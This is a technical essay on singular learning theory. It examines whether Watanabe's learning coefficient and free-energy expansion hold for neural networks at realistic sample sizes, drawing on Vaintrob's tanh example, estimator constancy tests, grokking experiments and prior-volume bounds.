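One line of work studies whether λ is stable when the function changes slightly. The integral of K^(−δ) near the optimal set is finite exactly when δ is less than λ. If it stays finite for all nearby functions, small changes can't lower λ much. *Algebraic estimates, stability of local zeta functions* reports that very little is known about this stability in arbitrary dimensions, even for complex analytic functions, and mentions a counterexample by Varchenko in three real dimensions. *Determinant values on lattices* (2026) proves a stability result for functions that depend on several outside parameters, with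 a bound that is uniform in those parameters. However, the space of integration has a fixed dimension.

Another approach is to bound the volumes directly. *Volume estimates of sublevel sets of real polynomials* (2017) gives upper bounds that depend on the polynomial's size and degree, the loss level and the dimension. *Uniform geometric estimates for sublevel sets* (2009) gives a related inequality whose constant is the same for all functions of a given complexity but depends on the dimension.

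In the product example, V(ε) tends to 1 as d grows, for any fixed ε. So any upper bound on the volume that holds for all these products and vanishes as ε goes to 0 must depend on either the dimension or the degree.

The argument also needs a lower bound on the volume of good parameters to show that the penalty isn't too large, since upper bounds show only that it isn't too small. The amplifier example shows that this volume can shrink exponentially with d while λ stays at 1/2.

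### What regular models require

For regular models, statisticians have worked out how fast d can grow with n. If all curvatures are close to 1, the posterior typically puts |w − w0|² near d/n. A term |w − w0|⁴ in the loss, multiplied by n, then contributes about d²/n. Katsevich proves that, under suitable bounds on the derivatives, the corrections to the Laplace approximation form a series in powers of d²/n. Without such bounds, they can grow like any power of d. *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) uses logistic regression to show that the condition d² ≪ n for a Gaussian approximation to the posterior can't be weakened in general. *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2026) allows larger d by expanding the logarithm of the integral, which is the quantity needed for the free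 energy. After L − 1 correction terms, the error is of order d^(L+1)/n^L. With 10,000 parameters and a million data points, that is 100 nats without corrections, 1 nat with one correction and 0.01 with two. The method still requires d/n to go to zero, because otherwise the posterior generally doesn't concentrate near the minimum.

An informative prior can relax these conditions. Spokoiny (2022), in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation*, replaces d with an effective dimension,

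p_G = trace of D²(D² + G²)^(−1),

where D² is the curvature of the total log-likelihood loss and G² is the precision of a Gaussian prior. A direction counts as nearly 1 if the data determine it and nearly 0 if the prior does. It is enough for p_G to be far below n for the posterior to concentrate, and for p_G³ to be far below n for the Gaussian approximation to be accurate, even if d is huge or infinite.

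The estimate λ̂ is closely related to the effective dimension p_G. For a quadratic loss and a Gaussian prior centred on its minimum, a perfect sampler at β = 1 gives a λ̂ of exactly p_G/2. In the earlier power-law model, p_G is therefore twice the slope, or 2,220 at a million data points. This relation is the closest these results come to supporting the inference that a sample is large enough if the coefficient is small.

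But Spokoiny's main results assume that the log-likelihood is concave, which he calls unrealistic for deep networks. They also support the Gaussian formula rather than Watanabe's. In the power-law model, the Gaussian formula gives the correct penalty by using all the curvatures and the prior, whereas Watanabe's λ log n is far too large.

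## What happens in a small network that learns the zero function?

Dmitry Vaintrob, who wrote the critical post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, tested the expansion on a small neural network in *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* (2026). He chose an example that favours singular learning theory, because the network is exactly singular and its learning coefficient λ is known. He concluded that even here λ matters only at astronomically large sample sizes. But he used the wrong value for λ, and part of his conclusion depends on it.

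The network has one input x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and 128 hidden units without biases:

f(x) = a_1 tanh(b_1 x) + … + a_128 tanh(b_128 x).

The network has 128 inner weights b_i and 128 output weights a_i, so d = 256. The correct output is zero for every input. If the labels carry normal noise of variance 1, the excess loss K is half the average of f(x)².

### Splitting the output into modes

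Vaintrob writes f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a sequence that begins 1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x. Any two of them are uncorrelated when x is normal. If H_k is the polynomial of degree k, scaled to have mean square 1, then

f(x) = Σ c_k H_k(x), and the average of f(x)² is Σ c_k².

Each term is a mode with its own share of the loss. Because tanh is an odd function, only odd degrees appear.

The coefficients c_k shrink quickly. H_k oscillates faster as k grows, with a wavelength near zero of about 2π/√k, and a smooth function almost cancels when averaged against a fast oscillation. How completely it cancels depends on how far the function stays smooth when x becomes a complex number. The nearest points where tanh(x) blows up are ±iπ/2, at a distance of π/2 from the real line. This makes c_k about exp(−(π/2)√k) for a unit with inner weight 1, and so

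c_k² ≈ exp(−π√k).

At k = 25 this is about 10^(−7), and at k = 99 it is about 3 × 10^(−14). Smaller inner weights move the blow-up further away, which makes the decay faster. Vaintrob plotted the squared coefficients for random networks with inner weights between −1 and 1, and the values followed the predicted law.

### How many modes a sample can resolve

With n data points, mode k adds n·c_k²/2 to the total expected loss. When this is far below 1, the data hardly constrain the mode. Suppose the inner weights lie between −1 and 1 and the prior gives the output weights variance 1/128, so that f stays of order one. Then n data points resolve the modes up to a degree of about (log n/π)². For a million data points that is degree 19, or ten odd modes. Adding hidden units doesn't change this number.

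Each resolved mode imposes one condition on the weights and so adds at most about 1/2 to the estimate λ̂. Counting odd modes gives

λ̂ ≲ (log n)²/(4π²),

which is 4.8 at a million data points. Vaintrob says that a more careful version of such a bound is easy to prove. He also conjectures that λ̂ actually grows like (log n)², up to a constant factor. Since λ̂ is the slope of the free energy in log n, the free energy would then grow like (log n)³, whereas Watanabe's leading term is linear in log n.

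To check this, Vaintrob sampled λ̂ at a range of temperatures, using the population loss so that the inverse temperature stands in for n. The results fitted quadratic growth. He warns that low-temperature sampling is notoriously hard to get right and that the measurement may be flawed. He predicted the eventual plateau by extrapolation, so the experiment is evidence only about the growth.

### The corrected coefficient

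*learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* gives the true λ as 64. If all the output weights are zero, the network outputs zero whatever its inner weights are. That leaves 128 free directions and 128 constrained ones, so λ is at most 128/2 = 64. Vaintrob thought that the more singular points, where inner weights also vanish, did not lower λ further.

They do. Benjamin Gerraty, a PhD candidate at the University of Melbourne, pointed this out in a comment, and Watanabe did so by email. Vaintrob agreed and said that he had misremembered the result. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives the exact formula for one input, one output and h hidden units, which he and Miki Aoyagi published in 2005:

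λ = (h + i² + i)/(4i + 2), where i is the integer part of √h.

For h = 128, i = 11 and λ = 260/46 ≈ 5.65. A more general theorem in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2008) gives the same number.

The coefficient λ is so low because the network can make its output small by shrinking its inner weights. When these weights have small size s, the Taylor series of tanh makes the mode of degree k proportional to s^k. Reducing s by a factor of e removes 128 nats of prior volume, one for each inner weight, but it also makes each resolved mode easier to satisfy, which adds back k nats. If m odd modes are resolved, the total added back is 1 + 3 + … + (2m − 1) = m². Shrinking therefore gives a net gain once m exceeds √128 ≈ 11.3. After that, the weights shrink just fast enough to keep the number of resolved modes near 11.3, and λ is about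 half that number. Watanabe's upper bound of √h/2 comes from a small-weight argument of this kind.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a counting rule that reproduces the exact value. The rule starts with 128 and subtracts the exponents in the Taylor series of tanh (1, 3, 5 and so on), smallest first. The first eleven exponents add up to 121, and the remaining 7 counts as 7/23 of the twelfth. The total count is therefore 11 + 7/23, and half of that is 5.65.

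The value 64 is correct for a different model, in which the inner weights are frozen at random values and only the output weights learn. Watanabe's paper compares this model with the fully trained network. The frozen network is regular and has λ = h/2, although it has half as many trainable parameters. In his formula for finite n, directions with little effect on the output contribute almost nothing until n is enormous, as in the earlier power-law example.

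These exact results assume bounded inputs, but normally distributed inputs are unbounded. For normal inputs, K is not analytic where the inner weights are zero, because tanh(bx), as a function of b, has a pole at b = iπ/(2x), which gets arbitrarily close to zero as x grows. The learning coefficient λ should still be 5.65, because finitely many Taylor terms determine it, but the hypotheses of Watanabe's theorem fail at the point that makes λ small.

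### How much of the astronomical threshold survives?

For λ̂ to reach 64, the data would have to resolve the first 128 odd modes, which takes about exp(16π), or 7 × 10^21, data points. That estimate still holds for the frozen network. For λ̂ to reach 5.65, the data need to resolve only 11 or 12 modes, which the bound allows at about 3 million data points. Replacing the approximate decay law with the actual Hermite coefficients of tanh lowers that figure to about a million. That is a lot of data for 256 parameters, but datasets of that size are common.

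Vaintrob replied that the correction doesn't change the fundamental issue, which is a reasonable argument for wider networks. With the corrected λ, the sample size still grows like exp(4.44·h^(1/4)), compared with exp(4.44·h^(1/2)) for the original value.

| Hidden units | True λ | Data needed before λ̂ can reach λ | Data needed if λ were h/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 5.65 | 3 × 10^6 | 7 × 10^21 |
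| 1,000 | 15.8 | 7 × 10^10 | 10^61 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 2 × 10^19 | 10^193 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 10^61 | 10^1,930 |

Even with 128 units, the free energy is far from λ log n when λ̂ first reaches λ, because λ̂ was smaller at every earlier sample size. We can bound the penalty directly. For fixed inner weights, the integral over the output weights is Gaussian, and averaging over the inner weights can only help. The penalty is therefore at most

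(1/2) Σ log(1 + n·c_k²),

where the c_k are the coefficients of tanh(x) itself. At a million data points, this sum is about 31 nats, whatever the width. But λ log n is 78 nats for the network with 128 units. If λ̂ then stayed at exactly 5.65, the gap of at least 47 nats would never close, and it would fall below a tenth of λ log n only at about 4 × 10^36 data points. So the correction rescues λ̂ from the astronomical threshold without doing the same for the free energy.

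λ̂ may not level off at 5.65 straight away either. The saving of k nats per mode holds only when the inner weights are already small. For weights near 1, the decay law gives a saving of about (π/2)√k, or 7.5 nats instead of 23 for the mode of degree 23. On this rough estimate, which treats the modes as independent, shrinking all the weights together doesn't pay until about 20 modes are resolved, at a few hundred million data points. λ̂ could climb well past 5.65 before coming back down.

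The widest network in the table is a counterexample to the argument that a small learning coefficient makes the expansion valid. It has d = 2 million parameters, so a sample of n = 1 million data points is smaller than d, and λ = 500 is tiny compared with both n and d/2. With the output weights' prior variance scaled to the new width, the true penalty is at most 31 nats, but the expansion's leading term, λ log n, is 6,908 nats, more than 200 times too large.

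### Which activations behave this way?

Vaintrob wrote that the conclusion generalizes to any analytic activation function. Gerraty objected that the conclusion depends on λ growing with width. In a two-layer linear network, λ stops growing once the hidden layer is wide enough, and Aoyagi's results show similar behaviour with a softmax output and in some ReLU networks. In these cases, the required sample size need not grow with width either.

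The linear case supports him. With one input and one output, the network computes f(x) = sx, where s is the sum of the products a_i·b_i. If the inner weights have variance 1 and the output weights have variance 1/h, s is close to a standard normal variable for large h, so the network behaves like the earlier flat-direction model with a single active coordinate. At any width, λ = 1/2, and λ̂ is within 1 percent of that at 100 data points.

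A ReLU network with one input and no biases is almost as simple. Its output is a straight line on each side of zero, so the data determine two slopes. With the same prior, the penalty is about log(1 + n/4), and λ̂ is close to 1 once there are about 100 data points. But if all the inner weights have the same sign, the output is automatically zero on one side. The data then determine only one slope, so the local coefficient there is 1/2, which is therefore the global λ. With 128 units, that region has a prior probability of 2^(−127), which adds 88 nats to its free energy, so it dominates only beyond about 10^77 data points. λ̂ levels off early, as Gerraty expected, but at twice the global λ. At a million data points, the expansion gives a penalty of 6.9 nats, while the true penalty is 12.4.

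Vaintrob agreed that linear networks have much lower learning coefficients and said the same of activations with "sparse" Taylor series, in which most terms are missing. Kurumadani's rule can be used to compare activations, because under it the learning coefficient depends on the exponents in the Taylor series. The table covers networks with one input and one output that learn the zero function. The values for tanh, e^x − 1 and the linear activation are exact, and the others are upper bounds.

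| Activation | Exponents | λ with 128 units | λ with 1 million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^x − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 7.75 | 707 |
| Swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)) | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | 5.89 | 500 |
| tanh, sin, arctan | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 5.65 | 500 |
| A series with doubling exponents | 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 3.50 | 10 |
| x − x³/3 | 1, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| x (linear) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The polynomial x − x³/3 is the first two terms of the Taylor series for tanh. Replacing tanh with this polynomial lowers λ from 500 to at most 1 in the widest network, even though the dropped terms are negligible when the inner weights are small. Vaintrob's example therefore applies to smooth activations whose Taylor series is infinite and has enough nonzero terms for λ to grow substantially with width. These include several common activations, but not all analytic ones, since polynomials are also analytic.

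The example also depends on having just one input. Vaintrob expects the gap between theory and practice to widen in messier settings, including those with more inputs, but counting modes suggests that this particular delay can shrink. With 100 inputs, there are 100 modes of degree 1 and 171,700 of degree 3. A frozen network with 10,000 hidden units has 10,000 output weights per output, so these modes are enough to constrain them all. If the random inner weights give each tanh an input of variance about 1, the nonlinear part of each hidden unit has a mean square of about 0.027 and is nearly uncorrelated with those of the other units. Under the scaling used above, about 400,000 data points are then enough to start resolving every output weight, compared with about 10^193 for a frozen network of the same width with one input.

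λ itself is much larger with many inputs and outputs. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, Kurumadani's rule gives an upper bound of 170,000, compared with 500,000 for the frozen network. Watanabe quotes a much lower bound for the same network, about 13,700, but he gets it from a formula for the limit of very large width. With 100 inputs, that limit requires vastly more than 10,000 units, and his underlying bound, minimised at the actual width, also gives 170,000.

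## Do estimates stay constant as the sample size or temperature changes?

If λ log n approximates a network's free energy well at realistic sample sizes, the slope of the free energy must already have settled at λ. The estimate λ̂ is that slope at a given inverse temperature β, so it should barely change as n or β varies over a wide range. Researchers can therefore test the expansion without knowing λ beforehand.

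The width of the range matters as much as the flatness. Write t for nβ, which acts as an effective sample size. If λ̂ equals λ from t = t0 up to t = n, the free energy, measured from the best loss, is

F = F(t0) + λ log(n/t0).

With a million data points, a plateau that starts at t0 = 1,000 covers only half of log n. The other half depends on F(t0), which could be far larger or smaller than λ log t0. So the second part of the test is to add up the slopes from high temperature down to β = 1 and compare the total with λ log n.

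### Running the test

1. Train networks on datasets of several sizes, spaced by constant factors.
2. For each network, run the sampler at values of t from about 1 up to n, and plot λ̂ against log t.
3. Integrate the slopes, using the network's actual prior rather than a pull towards the trained weights.
4. Repeat with weaker pulls and longer chains.

The estimate λ̂ should stay constant as t changes only if the multiplicity m is 1. Otherwise, according to the expansion, λ̂ should be about λ − (m−1)/log t, which rises slowly towards λ as t grows and gives a straight line when plotted against 1/log t.

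A different method could check the result. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* measures the volume of a basin at a finite loss cutoff. This volume includes the constant that the exponent leaves out. If the volume law holds at realistic cutoffs and m is 1, its log should be linear in the log of the cutoff, with slope λ.

Few people have run even the first half of the test on large networks. Chen and Murfet wrote in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) that studies of transformers had done little to examine the effect of β beyond choosing workable settings.

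### False plateaus

The pull towards the trained weights can by itself make the estimate plateau. Under a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h contributes (1/2)·th/(th + γ), which depends on t and the pull strength γ only through their ratio. Raising γ in proportion to t therefore gives a flat line for any quadratic loss. For the same reason, weakening the pull tenfold at fixed t has the same effect as raising β tenfold at fixed γ. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) chooses γ where λ̂ is locally insensitive to it, which amounts to a small constancy test over the range of γ tried.

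Slow mixing can have the same effect. A higher β requires smaller steps, and if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t while the number of steps stays the same, the chain gets no closer to equilibrium along flat directions as β rises. For the earlier power-law loss, K = Σ w_i²/i², 10,000 steps of size 0.1/t give an estimate of about 39 at both t = 72,000 and t = 1 million, whereas an ideal sampler would give 299 and 1,110.

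A third kind of false plateau appears when d exceeds n and only β varies. λ̂ can then settle at the coefficient of the sample loss instead of λ. In the earlier regression, it stayed near 50 although λ was 500. Researchers also have to vary n to rule this out.

### Toy models of superposition

The best evidence for the expansion in a neural network comes from a very small network that Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The network compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. It has 12 weights and 6 biases, so d = 18. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in many good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six features, while a pentagon drops one.

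The researchers derived exact local learning coefficients for these solutions. At a hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so the other 17 of the 18 directions affect it and λ is half of 17, or 8.5. At a pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias can also change without affecting the loss, so λ = 7. The hexagon has the lower loss, with a mean squared error of 0.048 compared with 0.069 for the pentagon.

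The expansion therefore predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer pentagons at small sample sizes and hexagons at large ones. Chen, Lau and colleagues sampled the posterior at different sample sizes and confirmed the main predicted switch.

The switch depends on the difference between two free energies, so predicting it is an easier test than matching either one. The formula gives each solution a constant c, which absorbs the prior volume and the log log n term. The log-likelihood uses half the squared error, so the hexagon's better fit lowers its relative free energy by about 0.0103 nats per data point, while its larger learning coefficient raises it by 1.5 log n. If the constants are equal, these effects cancel at about 1,010 data points, and each nat of difference between the constants shifts that number by about 115. At that sample size 1.5 log n is about 10 nats, so the switch would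 happen at about the same sample size if the solutions had equal λ and constants that differed by 10 nats. The experiment supports the picture of competing solutions in a model with far more data than parameters, but it doesn't show that λ̂ stays constant.

### Modular addition

The first of Vaintrob's two counterexamples in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* is a network that learns to add two numbers modulo a prime p. Such networks often show grokking, which means they memorise the training examples early and start to generalise much later, often suddenly. Vaintrob relies on *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023), which analyses grokking with mean-field theory, a method from physics for systems with many interacting parts.

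In a wide network with one hidden layer, the theory treats each hidden neuron's incoming weights as an independent draw from one distribution. The prior favours small weights, and the data favour neurons whose output correlates with the network's remaining error. That error depends on the distribution of neurons, so the researchers solve for both together. According to Vaintrob, the leading part of the free energy is the number of neurons times an integral over this distribution. Unlike λ, which must be rational, the integral can be irrational, and no singularity determines its value.

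A much simpler model shows how this can happen. Let the output be the average of N weights with independent standard normal priors, let the target be 1, and let K be half the squared error. Then

F = (1/2) log(1 + n/N) + (N/2)·n/(n + N).

The model has λ = 1/2 for any number of weights N, because the data constrain only the average of the weights. The second term of the free energy comes from shifting all the weights away from their prior mean, and it approaches half a nat per weight as n grows. With N = 1,000 and a million data points, the free energy is 503 nats, while λ log n is 6.9. The slope of the free energy against log n is 125 at a thousand data points and still 1.0, twice λ, at a million.

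The usual estimator would miss this contribution to the free energy because its pull is centred on the trained weights. With γ = 1, λ̂ would be within 1 percent of 1/2 at every t above 100,000, so it would pass the first part of the constancy test over the last tenfold range. Only an integral that starts from the real prior includes the other 496 nats. This is consistent with Watanabe's theorem, because the contribution stays bounded as n grows with N fixed.

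Vaintrob says that experiments confirm the mean-field prediction, but the paper's Langevin sampling experiments use a different task, in which a network with 700 hidden units and 105,700 weights learns a cubic function of 150 inputs from 3,000 data points. The measured distribution of neurons matched the theory well, and the match improved as the researchers scaled up the model. The network also began to learn the cubic part of the target with about a hundredth of the data that an infinitely wide network would need.

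For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues solve the equations numerically and compare the result with another researcher's experiments. They use p = 401 and 1,000 hidden units, which gives 1.2 million weights and 160,801 possible inputs. The calculation uses all the inputs, leaving none to test generalization. It also adds an unusual penalty on large weights to make the problem solvable.

Their numbers imply that λ̂ isn't constant near the transition. They vary the noise variance σ². The log-likelihood divides the squared error by σ², so lowering σ² acts like raising β. At first the average network explains none of the target, so the part of λ̂ due to this error grows in proportion to β. Then some neurons start to specialise. As σ² falls from 0.227 to 0.175, the unexplained fraction falls from 1 to 0.7, and this part of λ̂ falls by 36 percent. λ̂ could still plateau at much lower noise,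 but the theory doesn't include a comparison with λ there.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, measured λ̂ in similar networks and found that at the end of training it grew linearly with both p and the number of hidden units. They explain this with a formula for a generic solution, λ = K(3p − 1)/2, where K is the number of hidden units. But we would also expect linear growth with width if each neuron had a fixed number of degrees of freedom, as Vaintrob argues, so we can't use this result to decide between the two accounts.

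The formula can't be right for the paper's main experiment either. With p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, it gives λ = 80,896. There are only 53² = 2,809 possible inputs with 53 outputs each, and under squared error λ can't exceed half the total number of outputs, which is 74,439. The paper describes the formula as a reference value that trained networks may fall below. It also gives an upper limit of 27,136 for the memorizing solution, assuming that only the output weights are trained. Taken literally, these formulas make the generalizing solution more complex than the memorizing one, the opposite of what the measurements suggest. For the ordering to reverse, the generalizing network would have to use only about a third of its hidden units in distinct ways.

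### Low-rank factorisation

Vaintrob's second counterexample is a linear network that approximates a large matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The singular values of a matrix measure the strength of its independent components. Vaintrob reports that in trained networks, most singular values of a weight matrix roughly follow a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−α) and α between 0.3 and 0.5. Singular learning theory gives an interesting answer when some singular values are exactly zero, but here they shrink gradually. One can set those below a cutoff to zero, but there is no gap in the values where the cutoff would naturally go. With α = 0.4, for example, the 50th and 51st values differ by only 0.8 percent.

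Vaintrob says that the singular prediction fails badly for such matrices, even in how the free energy grows with n, but he leaves out the derivation. A rough calculation shows part of the problem. Suppose the network has 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 100 hidden units, so d = 200,000, and the target has 100 nonzero singular values i^(−0.4). If only r of them were nonzero, the exact coefficient would be, to within an eighth,

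λ = (100 + r)(3,900 − r)/8.

With output noise of variance 1, n data points hide singular values smaller than about √(1,000/n).

| Data points | Visible singular values | λ if the rest were zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6 | 51,600 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 57,300 |
| 40,000 | 100 | 95,000 |

The singular prediction nearly doubles as the sample grows tenfold, so no single coefficient describes this range. By this measure, the failure is milder than Vaintrob suggests, at least for λ̂. The estimate should level off above 40,000 data points, possibly while n is still below d. But λ would be larger than n at the start of that plateau, so the plateau wouldn't be an example of a sample being large enough because the coefficient is small.

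*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) measured λ̂ in factorised networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, trained on targets that the networks could represent. The theoretical coefficient is 100r − r²/2, and a curve fitted to the estimates was about 87r − 0.43r², so the estimates were roughly 13 percent too low. The networks had up to 20,000 weights, and the estimates used 500 data points. For r = 100 the true coefficient is 5,000, ten times the number of data points. The estimator can still come close because, as in the larger linear networks, there are enough examples to determine the map.

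The same paper includes a regular model whose estimates are below d/2. Lakkapragada fitted 500 points with polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 and got lower estimates when the inputs came from a narrower interval. He suggests that narrowing the interval makes the model singular because different coefficients can then give the same function, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

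A more likely explanation is that high powers of x are tiny on a short interval, so their coefficients hardly affect the loss. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, with γ = 1 as in his experiment and the usual β, an ideal sampler would give a λ̂ below 1.5 for a polynomial of any degree. The true learning coefficient at degree 1,000 is about 500. As in the power-law example, λ̂ would keep rising if it were measured at larger n and β.

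### Learning capacity at different sample sizes

The learning capacity of LaMont and Wiggins provides the most direct measurements across sample sizes. It is n² times the rate at which test loss falls with the sample size n. Once the capacity settles at the learning coefficient λ, the excess test loss falls as 1/n. If the excess falls more slowly, as n^(−a) with a below 1, the capacity keeps growing as n^(1−a).

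Chen, Chang and Chaudhari trained image classifiers on 200 to 50,000 examples and found that, for most networks, capacity was level at both ends of this range and rose in between. At the upper end, it was still growing for AllCNN (a convolutional network) and an LSTM (a recurrent network for text), but it levelled off for a fully connected network on MNIST, a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a simpler recurrent network on text.

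The fitting method favours a plateau. Differentiating noisy test losses amplifies the noise, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve in log n. Such a curve always levels off. They report that a polynomial fit, which required only that the capacity increase, gave similar estimates. But for the fully connected network, the uncertainty at 50,000 examples is almost as large as the estimate, so we can't tell from the data whether the capacity plateaus or grows steadily.

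The estimate for the residual network is more precise, with an uncertainty of about 20 percent, but the capacity would probably rise with larger samples. If it stayed at 5,805 for all larger samples, more data could reduce the test loss by at most 5,805/50,000, or 0.12 nats, from 0.43 to about 0.31. A loss of 0.31 nats seems high for photographs whose labels are mostly unambiguous.

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari also tried posterior sampling, adding examples to the dataset while the chains ran. This gave much larger capacities, and on CIFAR-10 the plateau at large sample sizes disappeared. This method is closer to the setting of Watanabe's theorem, which is about the Bayesian posterior, but they call it a coarse approximation and its estimates are noisy.

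### Where has a plateau appeared?

The table lists the systems above, where n is the number of examples, except for the text models, where n is the dataset size given in the paper.

| System | d | Largest n | d > n? | Evidence on constancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition model | 18 | not fixed | No, near the switch | Predicted switch seen |
| Cubic target | 105,700 | 3,000 | Yes | λ̂ not measured |
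| Modular addition, mean-field | 1.2 million | 160,801 | Yes | Not constant near transition |
| Modular addition, trained | 162,816 | under 2,809 | Yes | n not varied separately |
| Low-rank factorisation, trained | up to 20,000 | 500 | Yes, from rank 3 | Near theory at one n |
| LeNet, MNIST | 43,746 | 50,000 | No, at the largest n | Level capacity |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 78,902 | 50,000 | Yes | Level, very uncertain |
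| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 50,000 | Yes | Still rising |
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 50,000 | Yes | Level, but not with posterior sampling |
| Recurrent network, text | 13.5 million | 2 million | Yes | Level capacity |
| LSTM, text | 14 million | 2 million | Yes | Still rising |

Nine of the eleven systems have more parameters than data. Three of these nine showed a plateau, each time in the learning capacity of networks trained by gradient descent. No one has done the harder half of the test, comparing an integrated free energy with λ log n, on any of the nine.

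Two smaller pieces of evidence don't change this. Plummer varied β from 0.25 to 2 in a mixture model with three parameters and 200 data points, and found that the singular fluctuation declined smoothly, but this is a different quantity from λ̂. In Vaintrob's tanh network, λ̂ rose with β.

### Tracking learning without a plateau

λ̂ can be a useful measurement even if it never settles. In the main grokking experiment of Cullen and colleagues, averaged over 100 runs, λ̂ rose to a peak while the network memorised and then fell as validation accuracy improved. The researchers computed it from training data alone, yet it closely followed the validation loss. They are careful to say that they don't equate training time with sample size, since the dataset stays fixed throughout.

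Reinforcement learning shows a different pattern. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends Watanabe's free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal in a small grid, with the goal in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed directly for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the goal wherever it was. At each transition, the agent's regret (the reward it missed) fell sharply and λ̂ rose. They describe the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to the stages of gradient descent.

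Vaintrob admires many experiments of this kind, including one of his own with Nina Panickssery in which λ̂ distinguished memorizing from generalizing networks. He objects only to the inference that a singularity explains the results. A heat capacity measures how many directions matter at one temperature. This number can rise when an agent learns a more detailed policy or fall when a rule replaces memorized answers, whether or not the slope has reached its limit. In the grokking experiment, the trace of the Hessian, an ordinary measure of curvature, also peaked before generalization and then fell. The two measures diverged only later, when the trace started to rise again while λ̂ kept falling.

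Lakkapragada proposed, by analogy with chemical reactions, that the time a network takes to go from memorising to generalising depends exponentially on the change in its free energy. To test this, he trained 500 networks on modular addition, and 168 grokked. The relation had the expected sign, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in timing. In a second experiment, with 60 superposition models, the sign of the relation depended on how he detected the transitions.

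## What can be proved at a fixed sample size?

Watanabe's expansion is a problem here because it lets n grow while the model stays fixed. We can bound the expected free energy without the expansion, in a few lines, at any sample size and for any number of parameters. The bound uses V(ε), the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, instead of the learning coefficient λ.

### An upper bound from prior volume

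Choose any probability distribution ρ over the parameters and rewrite the marginal likelihood as an average over ρ. By Jensen's inequality, minus the log of an average is at most the average of minus the log, so

F_n ≤ n·(average of L_n under ρ) + KL(ρ‖φ).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ρ to the prior φ. If we choose ρ before seeing any data and then average over datasets, the sample loss becomes the population loss:

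E[F_n] ≤ n·L(w0) + n·(average of K under ρ) + KL(ρ‖φ).

The right-hand side is smallest when ρ has a density proportional to exp(−nK(w))φ(w), which gives

E[F_n] ≤ n·L(w0) − log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

A cruder choice of ρ is the prior restricted to parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. The average of K is then at most ε and the divergence is −log V(ε), so for every ε > 0

E[F_n] ≤ n·L(w0) + nε − log V(ε).

The bound doesn't require the loss to be analytic, so it covers ReLU networks. It also doesn't require the model to contain the true distribution q. The data points can be dependent, as long as each one follows q.

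A smaller ε reduces nε but also shrinks the prior volume V(ε). If V(ε) = cε^λ, the best choice is ε = λ/n, which puts the bound about ½ log(2πλ) nats above the version with the integral, or about 3 nats for λ = 50. The bound replaces λ log n with the prior volume at the scale that n data points can resolve, so it includes the constant c.

The table tests the volume bound on four earlier models at a million data points. The last column gives −log ∫ exp(−nK)φ.

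| Model | d | Expansion without remainder | Volume bound | Exact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 active coordinates, the rest idle | any | 691 | 728 | 725 |
| One weight with 1,000 amplifiers | 1,001 | 6.9 | 466.4 | 465.7 |
| Product of 100 squared weights | 100 | −253 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curvatures falling as 1/i² | 1 billion | 6.9 billion | 2,221 | 2,217 |

Nobody can compute V(ε) for a large network. But any set of parameters with K(w) ≤ ε has a prior probability of at most V(ε), so calculating the probability of one such set gives a valid bound. An estimate of λ can't replace this calculation, because λ gives only the rate at which V(ε) shrinks as ε approaches 0.

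### The missing lower bound

The free energy can be far below the bound. In the earlier regression with 1,000 weights and 100 data points, if the true weights are zero and the prior is standard normal, the integral bound allows the expected free energy to exceed n·L(w0) by up to 500 log 101, or about 2,308 nats. The actual excess is about 293 nats.

The bound is this loose because ρ can't depend on the data. Each dataset constrains only 100 directions in weight space, but different datasets constrain different directions, so a fixed ρ has to allow for all 1,000. Applying Jensen's inequality to the label noise alone, with the inputs held fixed, lowers the bound from 2,308 to about 343 nats. Measuring volume on the actual inputs instead of the whole population can therefore tighten the bound when there are more parameters than data.

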